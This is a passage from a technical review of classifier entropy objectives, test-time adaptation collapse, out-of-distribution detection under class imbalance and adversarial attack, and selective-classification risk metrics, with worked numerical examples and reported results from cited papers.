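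Suppose 90% of inputs belong to class A and 10% to class B, and a classifier labels all of them correctly with full confidence. Its marginal entropy is 0.33 nats, the same as for the real cat and dog images in the Inception Score example. A second classifier is just as confident but puts half of the inputs in each class, so at least 40% of its answers are wrong. Its marginal entropy is log 2 = 0.69 nats. Both have a conditional entropy of zero, so without labels the second classifier scores 0.37 nats higher on the objective despite being less accurate.

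The conditional entropy penalises a boundary through the middle of a class, but here the balance term can outweigh that penalty. Even if the second classifier gave both classes equal probability on half of the inputs, it would score 0.69 − 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.35, slightly more than the correct classifier.

Springenberg sketches a repair in an appendix to the CatGAN paper, though only as a possible extension. Maximising the marginal entropy amounts to minimising KL(p̄ ‖ u), the divergence of the average prediction p̄ from the flat distribution u. If the real class distribution t is known, −KL(p̄ ‖ t) can take the place of the balance term:

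| Average prediction | Balance term, equal classes | Balance term, 90 to 10 target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.33 | 0 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.69 | −0.51 |
| 100% A | 0 | −0.11 |

The correct classifier now scores best, but a classifier that never predicts B scores only 0.11 worse. If B made up 1% of the data, the difference would be 0.01. The reversed divergence KL(t ‖ p̄), which the AM Score uses, penalizes a classifier more for ignoring a rare class because it grows without limit as the average probability of any real class approaches zero.

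The repair also requires a target that matches the true class mix. If the target is wrongly set at 70 to 30, the correct classifier scores −0.12, while one that moves a fifth of all inputs from A to B scores a perfect 0. Developers can set the target by counting classes in labelled data if the mix in use is the same. Estimating the mix from the classifier's own predictions is riskier, because a classifier that already predicts class B too rarely will produce a target with too little of B.

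### Adapting to new inputs by lowering entropy

The same problem affects classifiers that keep learning in use. *Test-time adaptation* updates a trained classifier on the unlabelled inputs it receives, for example when fog or camera noise changes how familiar objects look. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed a simple version that processes each batch in three steps:

1. Rescale the network's features with the mean and variance of the current batch instead of those from training.
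2. Predict a class for each input and compute the average entropy of the predictions.
3. Adjust the scale and shift that follow each rescaling, less than 1% of the network's parameters, to lower this entropy. The change takes effect from the next batch.

On ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for rescaling alone. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the error rate was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with rescaling and 14.3% with Tent, so most of the improvement came from rescaling rather than from lowering entropy. Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8% on a harder change, from MNIST's handwritten digits to SVHN's house numbers.

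Wang and colleagues note that lowering the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give the most probable class all the probability. They try to prevent this by adjusting parameters that a whole batch shares. But a batch can have a trivial solution too, which is to give every input the same label. Suppose nine inputs belong to A and one to B, and for each input the correct class's logit is 1 higher than the other. The classifier labels all ten correctly, with an average entropy of 0.58. Adding 1 to every logit for A leaves the tenth prediction undecided but makes the other nine more confident, so the average entropy falls to 0.40. Adding 3 instead lowers it to 0.12, and the classifier then labels all ten inputs A.

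### What the balance term adds

SHOT, which Liang, Hu and Feng (2020) proposed in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, guards against this collapse with a balance term. It freezes the classifier's last layer and retrains the layers below on unlabelled images from the new source, maximising the same two entropy terms that CatGAN applies to real data. The full method also assigns provisional labels, or pseudo-labels, according to which class centre an image's features are closest to. The following accuracies are without them:

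| Dataset | Classes | No adaptation | Entropy alone | Entropy and balance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 31 | 79.3% | 83.5% | 87.3% |
| Office-Home | 65 | 60.2% | 55.5% | 70.5% |
| VisDA-C | 12 | 46.6% | 63.3% | 80.4% |

On Office-Home, entropy alone was worse than leaving the classifier unchanged, though it does not always do harm. The balance term helped on all three datasets.

In VisDA-C, where a classifier trained on rendered 3D models adapts to photographs, accuracy rose in ten of the 12 classes but fell from 67.6% to 50.7% for cars and from 82.2% to 79.0% for motorcycles. A balance term could cause such losses if those classes were over-represented in the photographs, although confusion between cars and trucks might also explain the drop for cars.

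Liang, Hu and Feng recognise that the term is unsuitable when some classes are absent, and they dropped it in a test where the new images covered only 25 of Office-Home's 65 classes. Accuracy without pseudo-labels still rose from 62.8% to 76.8%. They report no result with the term included, so the test does not show how much harm it would have done.

### Test inputs that arrive in order

Wang and colleagues shuffled their test images, so each batch contained a mixture of classes. A car's camera may instead record thousands of vehicles on a motorway before it records a pedestrian. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) found in *NOTE* that most existing adaptation methods do much worse on such time-ordered inputs. When every image in a batch shows a car, rescaling by the batch average can remove the features that identify a car. The entropy step then adapts the classifier to an unrepresentative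 mix of classes.

Their method, NOTE, addresses both problems. It keeps the training statistics for rescaling unless an individual input differs strongly from them. For the entropy step, it uses a memory of 64 past inputs, sorted by predicted class. Once the memory is full, NOTE replaces a random input from the memory's most common class whenever an input from another class arrives. After 1,000 inputs classified as cars and ten as pedestrians, the memory holds 54 cars and ten pedestrians, even though pedestrians make up only 1% of the stream.

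On corrupted CIFAR-10 images in time order, NOTE had an error rate of 21.1%, 15.1 percentage points lower than the best earlier method. On shuffled images, its error rate was 17.6%, compared with 17.8% for the best alternative. But the memory moves the mix towards equal classes even when they are not equally common over the long run. It also relies on predicted labels, so it cannot restore a class that the classifier has stopped predicting.

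The best earlier method in that comparison was LAME. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues introduced it in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022), where they found that adaptation methods can "fail catastrophically" when their settings were chosen for a different scenario. LAME adjusts only the network's output probabilities. It keeps them close to the original predictions while encouraging similar inputs to get similar labels. Because the network's weights don't change, a mistake on one batch cannot damage the classifier for later batches.

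Heavy noise, like unequal classes, can cause collapse. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran Tent on shuffled ImageNet images with added noise. Adaptation worked well at the third of five noise levels, but at the fifth the classifier gradually came to assign almost every image to the same class. The gradient, which determines how far the weights move, suddenly grew, then fell almost to zero because a classifier that is certain of every prediction has no entropy left to reduce.

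Niu and colleagues also tested mixed corruptions, batches of one to 64 images, and class mixes that changed over time. Networks that rescale each input separately were more stable in these tests than networks that use batch averages, but they could still collapse. The proposed remedy, SAR, ignores inputs with high entropy and favours weights where small changes barely affect the entropy. Tent is designed to lower entropy, but SAR treats a very low running average of the entropy as a sign of failure and restores the original weights.

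ROID, an adaptation method described in the survey *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), instead corrects for the current class mix. It averages the predictions in a batch to get p̂ and smooths the result:

p̄ₖ = (p̂ₖ + γ) / (1 + γK)

With two classes, smoothing turns a 90–10 batch average into 83–17 if γ is 0.1 and 63–37 if γ is 1. Smoothing is stronger when the batch looks balanced, so that small random differences do not favour a class.

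Researchers were still working on collapse in 2025 and 2026. *ZeroSiam* (2025) argues that earlier remedies still risk it in long or difficult deployments, and *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with penalties on the network's internal features. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) traces the failure to clusters of features that merge when the data change. Entropy minimisation then treats the merged region as one dominant class and compresses it further. The paper's correction balances the influence of the predicted classes, but its estimate of the class mix may get worse when the real mix is uneven or batches are very small relative to the number of classes.

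The 90 to 10 problem also appears in image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel as object or background. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) finds that lowering entropy can amplify whichever label is already more common. Its method, which combines class-balanced training signals with tightly restricted updates, outperformed the unadapted model on all four datasets tested.

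### Why rare classes look like outliers

Unequal classes in the training data cause a different problem for outlier detection. A classifier trained on few examples of a class tends to have low confidence on that class, and detectors treat low confidence as a sign of an outlier. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, observed that different detectors tend to flag rare classes as outliers. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) also describes the opposite error, in which classifiers often assign real outliers to common classes.

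Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, explain both errors by the choice of reference distribution. They assume that an outlier's features are independent of the familiar classes. Under that assumption, Bayes' rule gives

P(class | outlier) = P(class)

When an input carries no information about the class, a classifier can base its prediction only on the class frequencies. After training on 90% A and 10% B, an "undecided" prediction is therefore 90% A and 10% B, which has a confidence of 0.9. A genuine but unfamiliar-looking member of B might get 40% A and 60% B, so a confidence threshold would flag it before the uninformative input.

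Subtracting the training frequencies from the probabilities before taking the maximum reverses this order. The outlier scores 0 and the member of B scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. But a member of A scores only 0.1 even when the classifier is certain of its class. An outlier with a prediction of 75% A and 25% B scores 0.15, so it looks more familiar than that member of A.

The theorem gives a reference point, not a prediction of what a network will do. Jiang and colleagues assume that the softmax output equals the true conditional probability even on outliers, which training does not ensure. A ReLU network can give one class a probability close to 1 on inputs far from the training data. The independence assumption is also doubtful for outliers that resemble a familiar class.

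### Results for common and rare classes

Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on subsets of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes and tested them on four outlier collections: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. They modified four existing scores without retraining the classifiers. One of these, GradNorm, measures the gradient of KL(u ‖ p) with respect to the network's weights, where u is the uniform distribution and p is the prediction. A small gradient suggests an outlier, because the prediction is already close to uniform. The modified version replaces u with the training class distribution. They multiplied ODIN and the energy score by one minus the cosine similarity between the prediction and that distribution.

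The table gives the average percentage of outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, for the most unequal training set:

| Score | Original | Using the training class distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 95.4 | 94.5 |
| ODIN | 95.5 | 72.7 |
| Energy | 95.3 | 78.8 |
| GradNorm | 80.5 | 70.1 |

Random guessing would accept 95% of outliers, so three of the original scores were useless at this threshold. Subtracting the class frequencies from confidence barely helped.

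For GradNorm, Jiang and colleagues also compared the outliers with familiar images from common classes (more than 100 training images each) and rare classes (fewer than 20). Each cell shows the percentage of outliers accepted before and after the change:

| Outliers | Common classes | Intermediate classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 66.5 → 51.9 | 69.5 → 42.3 | 75.8 → 37.6 |
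| SUN | 73.2 → 78.8 | 75.7 → 73.4 | 80.8 → 70.3 |
| Places | 82.7 → 88.0 | 84.4 → 83.3 | 88.9 → 81.0 |
| Textures | 83.6 → 83.4 | 85.5 → 79.9 | 86.6 → 77.0 |

Averaged over the four collections, the improvement was 16.5 percentage points for rare classes and one point for common classes. For scenes, detection worsened for common classes, probably because confident predictions of a common class lie closer to the new reference distribution. These losses matter more if common classes dominate in use as they did in training. The comparison also calculates the error separately for each group, but a deployed detector needs one threshold for all classes.

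The size of the benefit depends on which classes are rare. When Jiang and colleagues drew ten new training sets at random, the modified GradNorm accepted 69.7% of outliers on average and the original 75.6%, a gap of about six points, compared with ten on the first set. Cosine similarity used alone as the score accepted 86.8% on the new sets, up from 72.7% on the first. This is a reason for caution about the large gains for ODIN and energy, which rely on the same similarity and were not tested on the new sets.

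Estimating the class distribution of the training set worked about as well as counting labels. With a smaller network, the modified GradNorm accepted 67.5% of outliers when the distribution came from the classifier's average predictions on its training images, and 67.6% when it came from the labels. This comparison does not test estimates made while the classifier is in use, when the class proportions may differ.

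The modified energy score helped little on outliers that resemble the familiar data, where the independence assumption is weakest. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 classes of unequal size and tested on CIFAR-100 images, the score reduced the share of outliers accepted from 66.7% to 64.2%. With the datasets reversed, the share rose from 86.2% to 86.6%.

Some methods that train on outliers still use a flat target. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines its outlier loss as the divergence from a uniform distribution, although its training classes are not equally common. In the 90 to 10 example, KL(u ‖ p) would penalise a prediction of 90% A and 10% B by 0.51, even though that is the right prediction for an input with no information about its class. The practical advantage of a flat target is that a simple confidence threshold can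 detect the outliers. A classifier trained towards 90 to 10 on outliers would give them a confidence of 0.9, so its detector would have to measure distance from the class distribution instead.

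## What out-of-distribution detectors miss, with and without an attacker

A detection score corrected for class frequencies still comes from a classifier that learned only to tell its own classes apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the extended version of a position paper by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), argues that no score from such a classifier can reliably show whether an input comes from a different source. Their experiments use unaltered outliers, and detection becomes much harder when an attacker alters the inputs.

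### Scores from logits and scores from features

*Logit-based* scores use the classifier's outputs. The most common is the maximum softmax probability, also called confidence. Others are the entropy of the prediction, the largest logit and the energy. Unlike confidence and entropy, the largest logit and the energy depend on the size of the logits as well as the gaps between them.

*Feature-based* scores use the activations f of the last hidden layer. For the *Mahalanobis distance*, a developer computes the average features μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

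M(x) = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The covariance matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions where familiar inputs vary little. Suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the nearest average along the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1, and one 2 units from it along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16.

### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

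Logit-based scores measure uncertainty about an input's label, and detectors use it as a substitute for uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution. The two can differ. A photograph of a desk may fit several ImageNet classes, such as "keyboard" and "monitor", so a classifier should be uncertain about the label even though the photograph is clearly in-distribution. A classifier of cars and trucks may reasonably favor "truck" for a dog if the dog happens to share the features that separate trucks from cars.

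Li and colleagues found that classifiers can be uncertain about images from classes they were trained on and confident about images from other classes. Predictions were less certain for ImageNet photographs to which human annotators had given several labels than for other ImageNet photographs. The AUROC for separating these multi-label photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from other classes, was only about 0.6. Predictions for images of striped patterns, which are not an ImageNet class, were about as confident as those for familiar images. A small network trained on cars and trucks was as confident about dogs as about trucks.

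Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three outlier collections, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images also accepted 66.5% of outliers on average. Thresholds set the same way on the other logit-based scores all accepted over 60%.

The errors also occur in text. A language model trained on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, accepted at least 95% of examples from SNLI, a similar dataset built from image captions, which is no better than guessing. But SNLI has the same three labels, so the model's confidence may have been justified. Accepting these examples is a mistake if the developer wants to detect a new source, but may not be if they only want to detect questions the model cannot answer.

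*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar overlap in classifiers trained with some wrong labels. Low-confidence mistakes made up 93.2% of all mistakes on in-distribution inputs, and their energy scores fell in the same range as those of outliers. A detector that flags such inputs may still be useful for catching wrong answers, but a flag does not mean the input is out of distribution.

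### Dogs that look like cats, and the oracle test

Feature-based scores fail when the training task doesn't require the classifier to learn the features that distinguish outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network on the CIFAR-10 classes for aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, but Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, because the network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs.

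To estimate how well a network's features can separate familiar inputs from outliers, Li and colleagues trained an *oracle*, a linear classifier, on the features of both groups and tested it on other examples from the same groups. Real detectors do not have this advantage, because nobody knows in advance which outliers will arrive. If the oracle's AUROC is 0.94, Li and colleagues call the remaining 0.06 irreducible error.

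The oracle is a useful estimate of the best possible result, but a detector could exceed it. If the features of outliers formed a ring around those of familiar inputs, no straight boundary could separate the two groups, but distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. "Irreducible" also applies only to one trained network, since another may learn features that separate the same images.

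Even when the features contain enough information, a detector may fail to pick out the ones that matter. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which features vary most, to familiar images and outliers together, and kept the number of directions that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped one network detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist's plants and animals.

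### Outliers in training, ensembles and larger models

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies, including Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to give all classes equal probability on sample outliers. It improved detection on most datasets of new classes but not on MNIST digits, probably because they look so different from the photographs used as training outliers.

One test of an added "unseen" class used a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unseen but did poorly on hamsters and mice. However, two classes are a very narrow sample of everything else. Rashid and colleagues trained a reject class on far more varied images, and it missed few ordinary outliers. Li and colleagues object that developers often cannot collect a representative sample, for example of the objects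 a self-driving car might meet.

*Ensembles* train several networks and measure how much they disagree:

disagreement = H[average prediction] − average H[prediction]

The disagreement between networks is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. CatGAN uses the same two entropy terms for real data, but averages over inputs instead of networks. If two networks predict 90–10 and 10–90, their average prediction has entropy 0.69 and each separate prediction has entropy 0.33, so the disagreement is 0.37. If both predict 50–50, the disagreement is zero.

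This kind of disagreement estimates *epistemic uncertainty*, doubt about which model is right. Li and colleagues argue that this differs from doubt about where an input came from, because unlimited familiar data would remove epistemic uncertainty but outliers would still exist. They tested this with a probability distribution over the weights of a network's last layer. As the training data grew, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse. The argument is weaker for whole networks, which can agree on every familiar input and still disagree on unfamiliar ones, however much familiar data they are trained on.

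*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) accepts the distinction and leaves outlier detection out of its main tests of epistemic uncertainty. In a supplementary test, however, an ensemble of its models detected outliers better overall than the other methods tested.

Larger models did better but did not solve the problem. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images also accepted 83.2% of ImageNet-OOD with ResNet-18, a small network, and 56.2% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large one trained on images from the internet. Even with the larger network, the oracle's error was over 5%, and the best of six real detectors did worse. Some large models also had an unfair advantage because they had trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD, so its classes were not new to them.

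### Why a better model of familiar data can detect worse

A generative model can estimate p(x), how common an input x is among familiar data, without class labels. But the probability that x is an outlier also depends on how common x is among outliers. Li and colleagues illustrate this with numbers drawn from two normal distributions with variance 1, one with mean 0 for familiar data and one with mean 2 for outliers.

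An exact model of the familiar data treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although 2 is far more likely to be an outlier. Its AUROC is 0.86. A model that wrongly places the familiar mean at minus infinity ranks larger numbers as more unusual, and its AUROC is 0.92, the highest possible here. If the outliers had a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08 and the exact model's would still be 0.86. The best detector therefore depends on the outliers, and this example gives a developer who knows nothing about them no reason to prefer a bad model.

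Real models behaved similarly. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet failed to detect textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy versions, but it did reasonably well on iNaturalist. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a simple model of ImageNet features less accurate, it steadily got better at detecting ImageNet-OOD.

### Replies, and benchmarks where detectors work

Some reported failures come from faulty tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) examined a benchmark of scanned documents that treated memos as outliers, even though the data used to train the network and fit the detector included memos. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose from 0.326 to 0.911 for one detector and from 0.555 to 0.937 for Mahalanobis distance.

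Balachandran suggests suspecting this mistake when a supervised linear classifier separates the supposed outliers almost perfectly but every ordinary detector scores below 0.65. Among 24 standard pairs of familiar data and outliers, only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as outliers fit this pattern, and Balachandran considers that pair difficult rather than faulty. The mistake is therefore unlikely to explain most failures on standard benchmarks. The corrected tests also support Li and colleagues' distinction between what features contain and what a detector can find. For one newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, ordinary detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, but the supervised classifier scored 0.88.

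Out-of-distribution detectors often work. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) reports that Mahalanobis distance, used with a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, had an average AUROC of 0.995 over eight outlier datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, the average was 0.951.

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein count Mahalanobis methods among the most effective detectors on ImageNet, though results vary greatly between networks. They trace this variation to differences in the length of feature vectors and reduce it by dividing each vector by its length. Results also depend heavily on which outliers are used for testing. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) tested a detector with ImageNet as the familiar data. It scored 0.91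 on iNaturalist but 0.72 on SSB-hard, whose classes resemble ImageNet's.

These results are compatible with the criticism. A detection score can be useful when outliers differ from familiar inputs in features the classifier has learned, as they do in many benchmarks. High benchmark performance does not show that untested outliers will also differ in such features.

### Four outcomes to score separately

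An attacker can target the detector as well as the classifier. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that should slow down in fog. If an attacker makes the detector score the foggy scene as in-distribution, the car does not slow down. An attacker could also make the detector reject an ordinary road sign.

Robustness tests measure four different outcomes:

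| Outcome | What the attacker alters | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The detector accepts an outlier as normal | An outlier | Miss rate for outliers |
| The detector rejects a normal input as an outlier | A familiar input | False-alarm rate |
| The classifier gives the wrong class | A familiar input | Accuracy on altered inputs |
| The detector flags the alteration | A familiar input | Share of altered inputs flagged |

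Flagging the same input can be wrong in one test and right in another. If an attacker alters a photograph of a horse, the detector should accept it in a test of false alarms, because it still shows a familiar class, but should flag it in a test of attack detection. A single "robust AUROC" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper explains which inputs the attacker altered and what the detector should have done with them.

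Separate rates for errors and flags also do not show how often an attack succeeds against the whole system. Suppose the classifier mislabels 80 of 100 altered images and the detector flags 60 of the 100. Between 20 and 40 wrong answers could get through, depending on which images the detector flagged, so an evaluator has to count the images that were both mislabeled and not flagged.

### Sixteen detectors and attacks on the classifier

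In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether 16 detectors flag altered images. All 16 are *post-hoc*, meaning developers can add them to a trained classifier without retraining it. The attacks were designed only to make the classifier wrong. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 classifier was 76.2% accurate on unaltered images, and each attack succeeded at least 93% of the time.

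The table gives the AUROC for telling altered ImageNet images from unaltered ones. PGD makes many small adjustments, FGSM makes a single one, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The last attack in the table visibly changes only one patch of the image.

| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.041 | 0.705 | 0.608 | 0.222 |
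| Energy | 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.638 | 0.106 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.581 | 0.484 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.9995 | 0.529 | 0.492 | 0.900 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.952 | 0.733 | 0.651 | 0.510 |

Energy scored close to zero against PGD because it rated nearly all the altered images as more familiar than unaltered ones. Mahalanobis distance detected almost all the PGD images, presumably because the attack pushed their features far from every class average, but it did no better than guessing against DeepFool, which makes smaller changes. Lorenz and colleagues judge all 16 detectors inadequate and credit only the two Mahalanobis methods with partial success.

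Even the partial success may not hold against an attacker who knows about the detector. Changes that fool a classifier do not necessarily fool a detector. If the predicted class depended on one feature and the detection score on another, an attack on the class would leave the detection score unchanged, and the detector would appear robust even though the attack had not targeted it.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured the difference on altered CIFAR-10 images with their own defence, ATD, and with OSAD, which trains on attacked in-distribution images and adds layers that remove noise.

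| Defence | Target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAD | Classifier | 41.9% | 0.813 |
| OSAD | Detector | 77.7% | 0.544 |
| ATD | Classifier | 62.2% | 0.918 |
| ATD | Detector | 84.7% | 0.837 |

OSAD's AUROC for detection was 0.827 without an attack, and attacking the classifier hardly changed it. Attacking the detector reduced it almost to the level of guessing. OSAD's original evaluation had included only attacks on the classifier. Attacks on the detector did less damage to classification than attacks on the classifier did, so detection and classification each need to be tested with their own attack.

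### Training a discriminator against attacks

ATD stands for Adversarially Trained Discriminator. It adapts a GAN's discriminator to separate familiar inputs from outliers:

1. A classifier already trained to resist attacks converts images into features.
2. A generator produces artificial features that the discriminator should reject.
3. The discriminator learns to accept familiar images and reject both generated features and real outliers, here photographs of food.
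4. During this training, attacks alter the familiar images and the real outliers, but not the generated features.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not attack the generated features, because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator and attacking its output made the results worse. The next table uses CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and attacks that can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. ALOE trains with attacks on both familiar images and outliers, while HAT attacks only familiar images.

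| Detector | No attack | Familiar images altered | Outliers altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Vision transformer, confidence | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| ALOE, confidence | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| HAT, recalibrated logits | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

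The best detector on unaltered images became useless when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were attacked. ATD's AUROC was about five points lower on unaltered images but much higher under every attack, even though its attacker took 100 steps and the other methods' attackers took ten. Its robustness depends heavily on using features from an attack-resistant classifier. With features from an ordinary classifier, its AUROC was only 0.029 when both groups were attacked.

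Lyons Keenan and colleagues later compared several methods using the same classifier architecture and the same training outliers. Their own method, HALO, adds two things to Outlier Exposure: a penalty for predictions that change under attack, on both familiar images and outliers, and a term that limits the loss of ordinary accuracy. These are the results for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100:

| Training | No attack | Familiar images altered | Outliers altered | Both altered |
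|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 0.906 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| ATOM (attacks on outliers) | 0.914 | 0.033 | 0.498 | 0.001 |
| TRADES (attacks on familiar images) | 0.717 | 0.573 | 0.586 | 0.445 |
| ALOE (attacks on both) | 0.738 | 0.508 | 0.537 | 0.319 |
| ATD | 0.801 | 0.536 | 0.605 | 0.350 |
| HALO | 0.834 | 0.669 | 0.675 | 0.489 |

ATD did less well here than in its own paper, partly because the outliers were different. With both groups altered, it scored 0.955 when the outliers were MNIST digits, but between 0.35 and 0.46 on the other five collections. An average that includes an easy collection can hide these low scores. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD overfits to simple images such as digits.

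They also argue that a robust classifier is not necessarily a robust detector. In a two-dimensional example, training with attacks on familiar points kept the classifier accurate on those points under attack, but altered outliers still got past the detector. Only training with attacks on both groups protected against both. The results on images fit this pattern less well, since TRADES, which never trains on outliers, withstood the combined attack better than ALOE and ATD.

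### Smoothing with random noise

ROSS, the defence of Stoica and colleagues, needs no retraining. It adds random noise to an image 25 times, computes an existing detection score for each copy, and takes the median. An attack that works only for one exact arrangement of pixels then has less effect. ROSS also measures how much the scores vary, because outliers tend to have less stable scores. If m is the median score, d is the median distance of the 25 scores from m, and S₉₅ is the value that 95% of familiar validation images exceed, the final score is

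S = min(S₉₅, m) + max(0, m − S₉₅) × (1 + λ/d)

Higher scores mean the image is more familiar. Suppose S₉₅ is 0.6, λ is 0.05, and two images both have a median of 0.8. If d is 0.03 for one and 0.2 for the other, they score 1.13 and 0.85. An image with a median of 0.5 scores 0.5 however stable it is, so ROSS does not raise the scores of images that are consistently unfamiliar.

Under the formula, S exceeds S₉₅ exactly when m does, so the stability bonus changes no decisions at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. Any benefit at that threshold comes from the median. The bonus can matter at stricter thresholds and for AUROC. However, the paper reports an average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 of 45.8% with the bonus and 53.8% without it, which suggests that its FPR95 uses a different threshold, such as the one that catches 95% of outliers.

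The amount of noise determines the trade-off between clean and attacked performance. The table shows average AUROCs for CIFAR-10, using a base score called GEN (a generalised form of entropy) and the same limit of 8/255 per pixel.

| Noise level | No attack | Familiar images altered | Outliers altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.549 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 (chosen setting) | 0.847 | 0.569 | 0.543 |
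| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.558 | 0.505 |

GEN without smoothing scored 0.260 when the attack altered familiar images and 0.035 when it altered outliers. ROSS is a large improvement, but under this attack it remains close to guessing. Its headline gain of up to 40 points over earlier methods is a rise from 0.196 to 0.588 with another base score, and 0.588 is also close to guessing. ROSS is more useful against weaker attacks. With a limit of 4/255, the chosen setting scored about 0.72 whether the attack altered familiar images or outliers. On CIFAR-100, every version scored below 0.5 at the stronger limit.

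The main attacks on ROSS target the base score, not the smoothed score it uses to make decisions. So Stoica and colleagues also attacked the smoothed score directly in a smaller test on CIFAR-10, with five noisy copies and a limit of 4/255. This attack was slightly weaker, leaving the AUROC about three points higher. They attribute the difference to noisy scores giving an attacker less precise guidance. They report attacks on familiar images and on outliers separately, but not the harder case in which an attacker alters both.

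## Measuring errors against the share of inputs answered

When a classifier can decline to answer, its error rate has to be reported together with how often it answers. *Selective classification* is the study of such systems. A selective classifier consists of a classifier, a confidence score for each prediction, and a threshold. It answers when the score reaches the threshold and otherwise abstains, sometimes passing the input to a person or a second model. The score is often the softmax confidence, but it can also be an entropy, an energy or a distance between features, with the sign reversed where necessary so that a higher score means greater confidence.

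### Coverage and two kinds of risk

Three quantities describe a selective classifier at a given threshold:

- coverage = accepted inputs / all inputs
- selective risk = accepted errors / accepted inputs
- generalized risk = accepted errors / all inputs

Generalized risk is therefore coverage times selective risk. Suppose a classifier labels ten inputs, ranked from most to least confident, and gets the fourth and the ninth wrong:

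| Inputs accepted | Errors accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Top 8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| All 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Accepting eight inputs instead of four halves the selective risk, because the four additional answers are all correct. The generalized risk stays the same, because the number of errors among the accepted inputs does not change.

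Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, recommend the two risks for different uses. Selective risk suits a patient who has received a diagnosis from the system and wants to know how likely that diagnosis is to be wrong. Generalized risk applies before anyone knows whether the system will accept a new input, and is the chance that the system will accept the input and misclassify it. A system that always abstains has a generalized risk of zero, so generalized risk means little without the coverage.

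### How one confident error dominates the usual score

Researchers who compare methods usually have no particular threshold in mind, so they average over all of them. The most common summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better. For the ten inputs above, AURC is the mean of the selective risks for the top one, the top two and so on up to all ten, which is 0.131.

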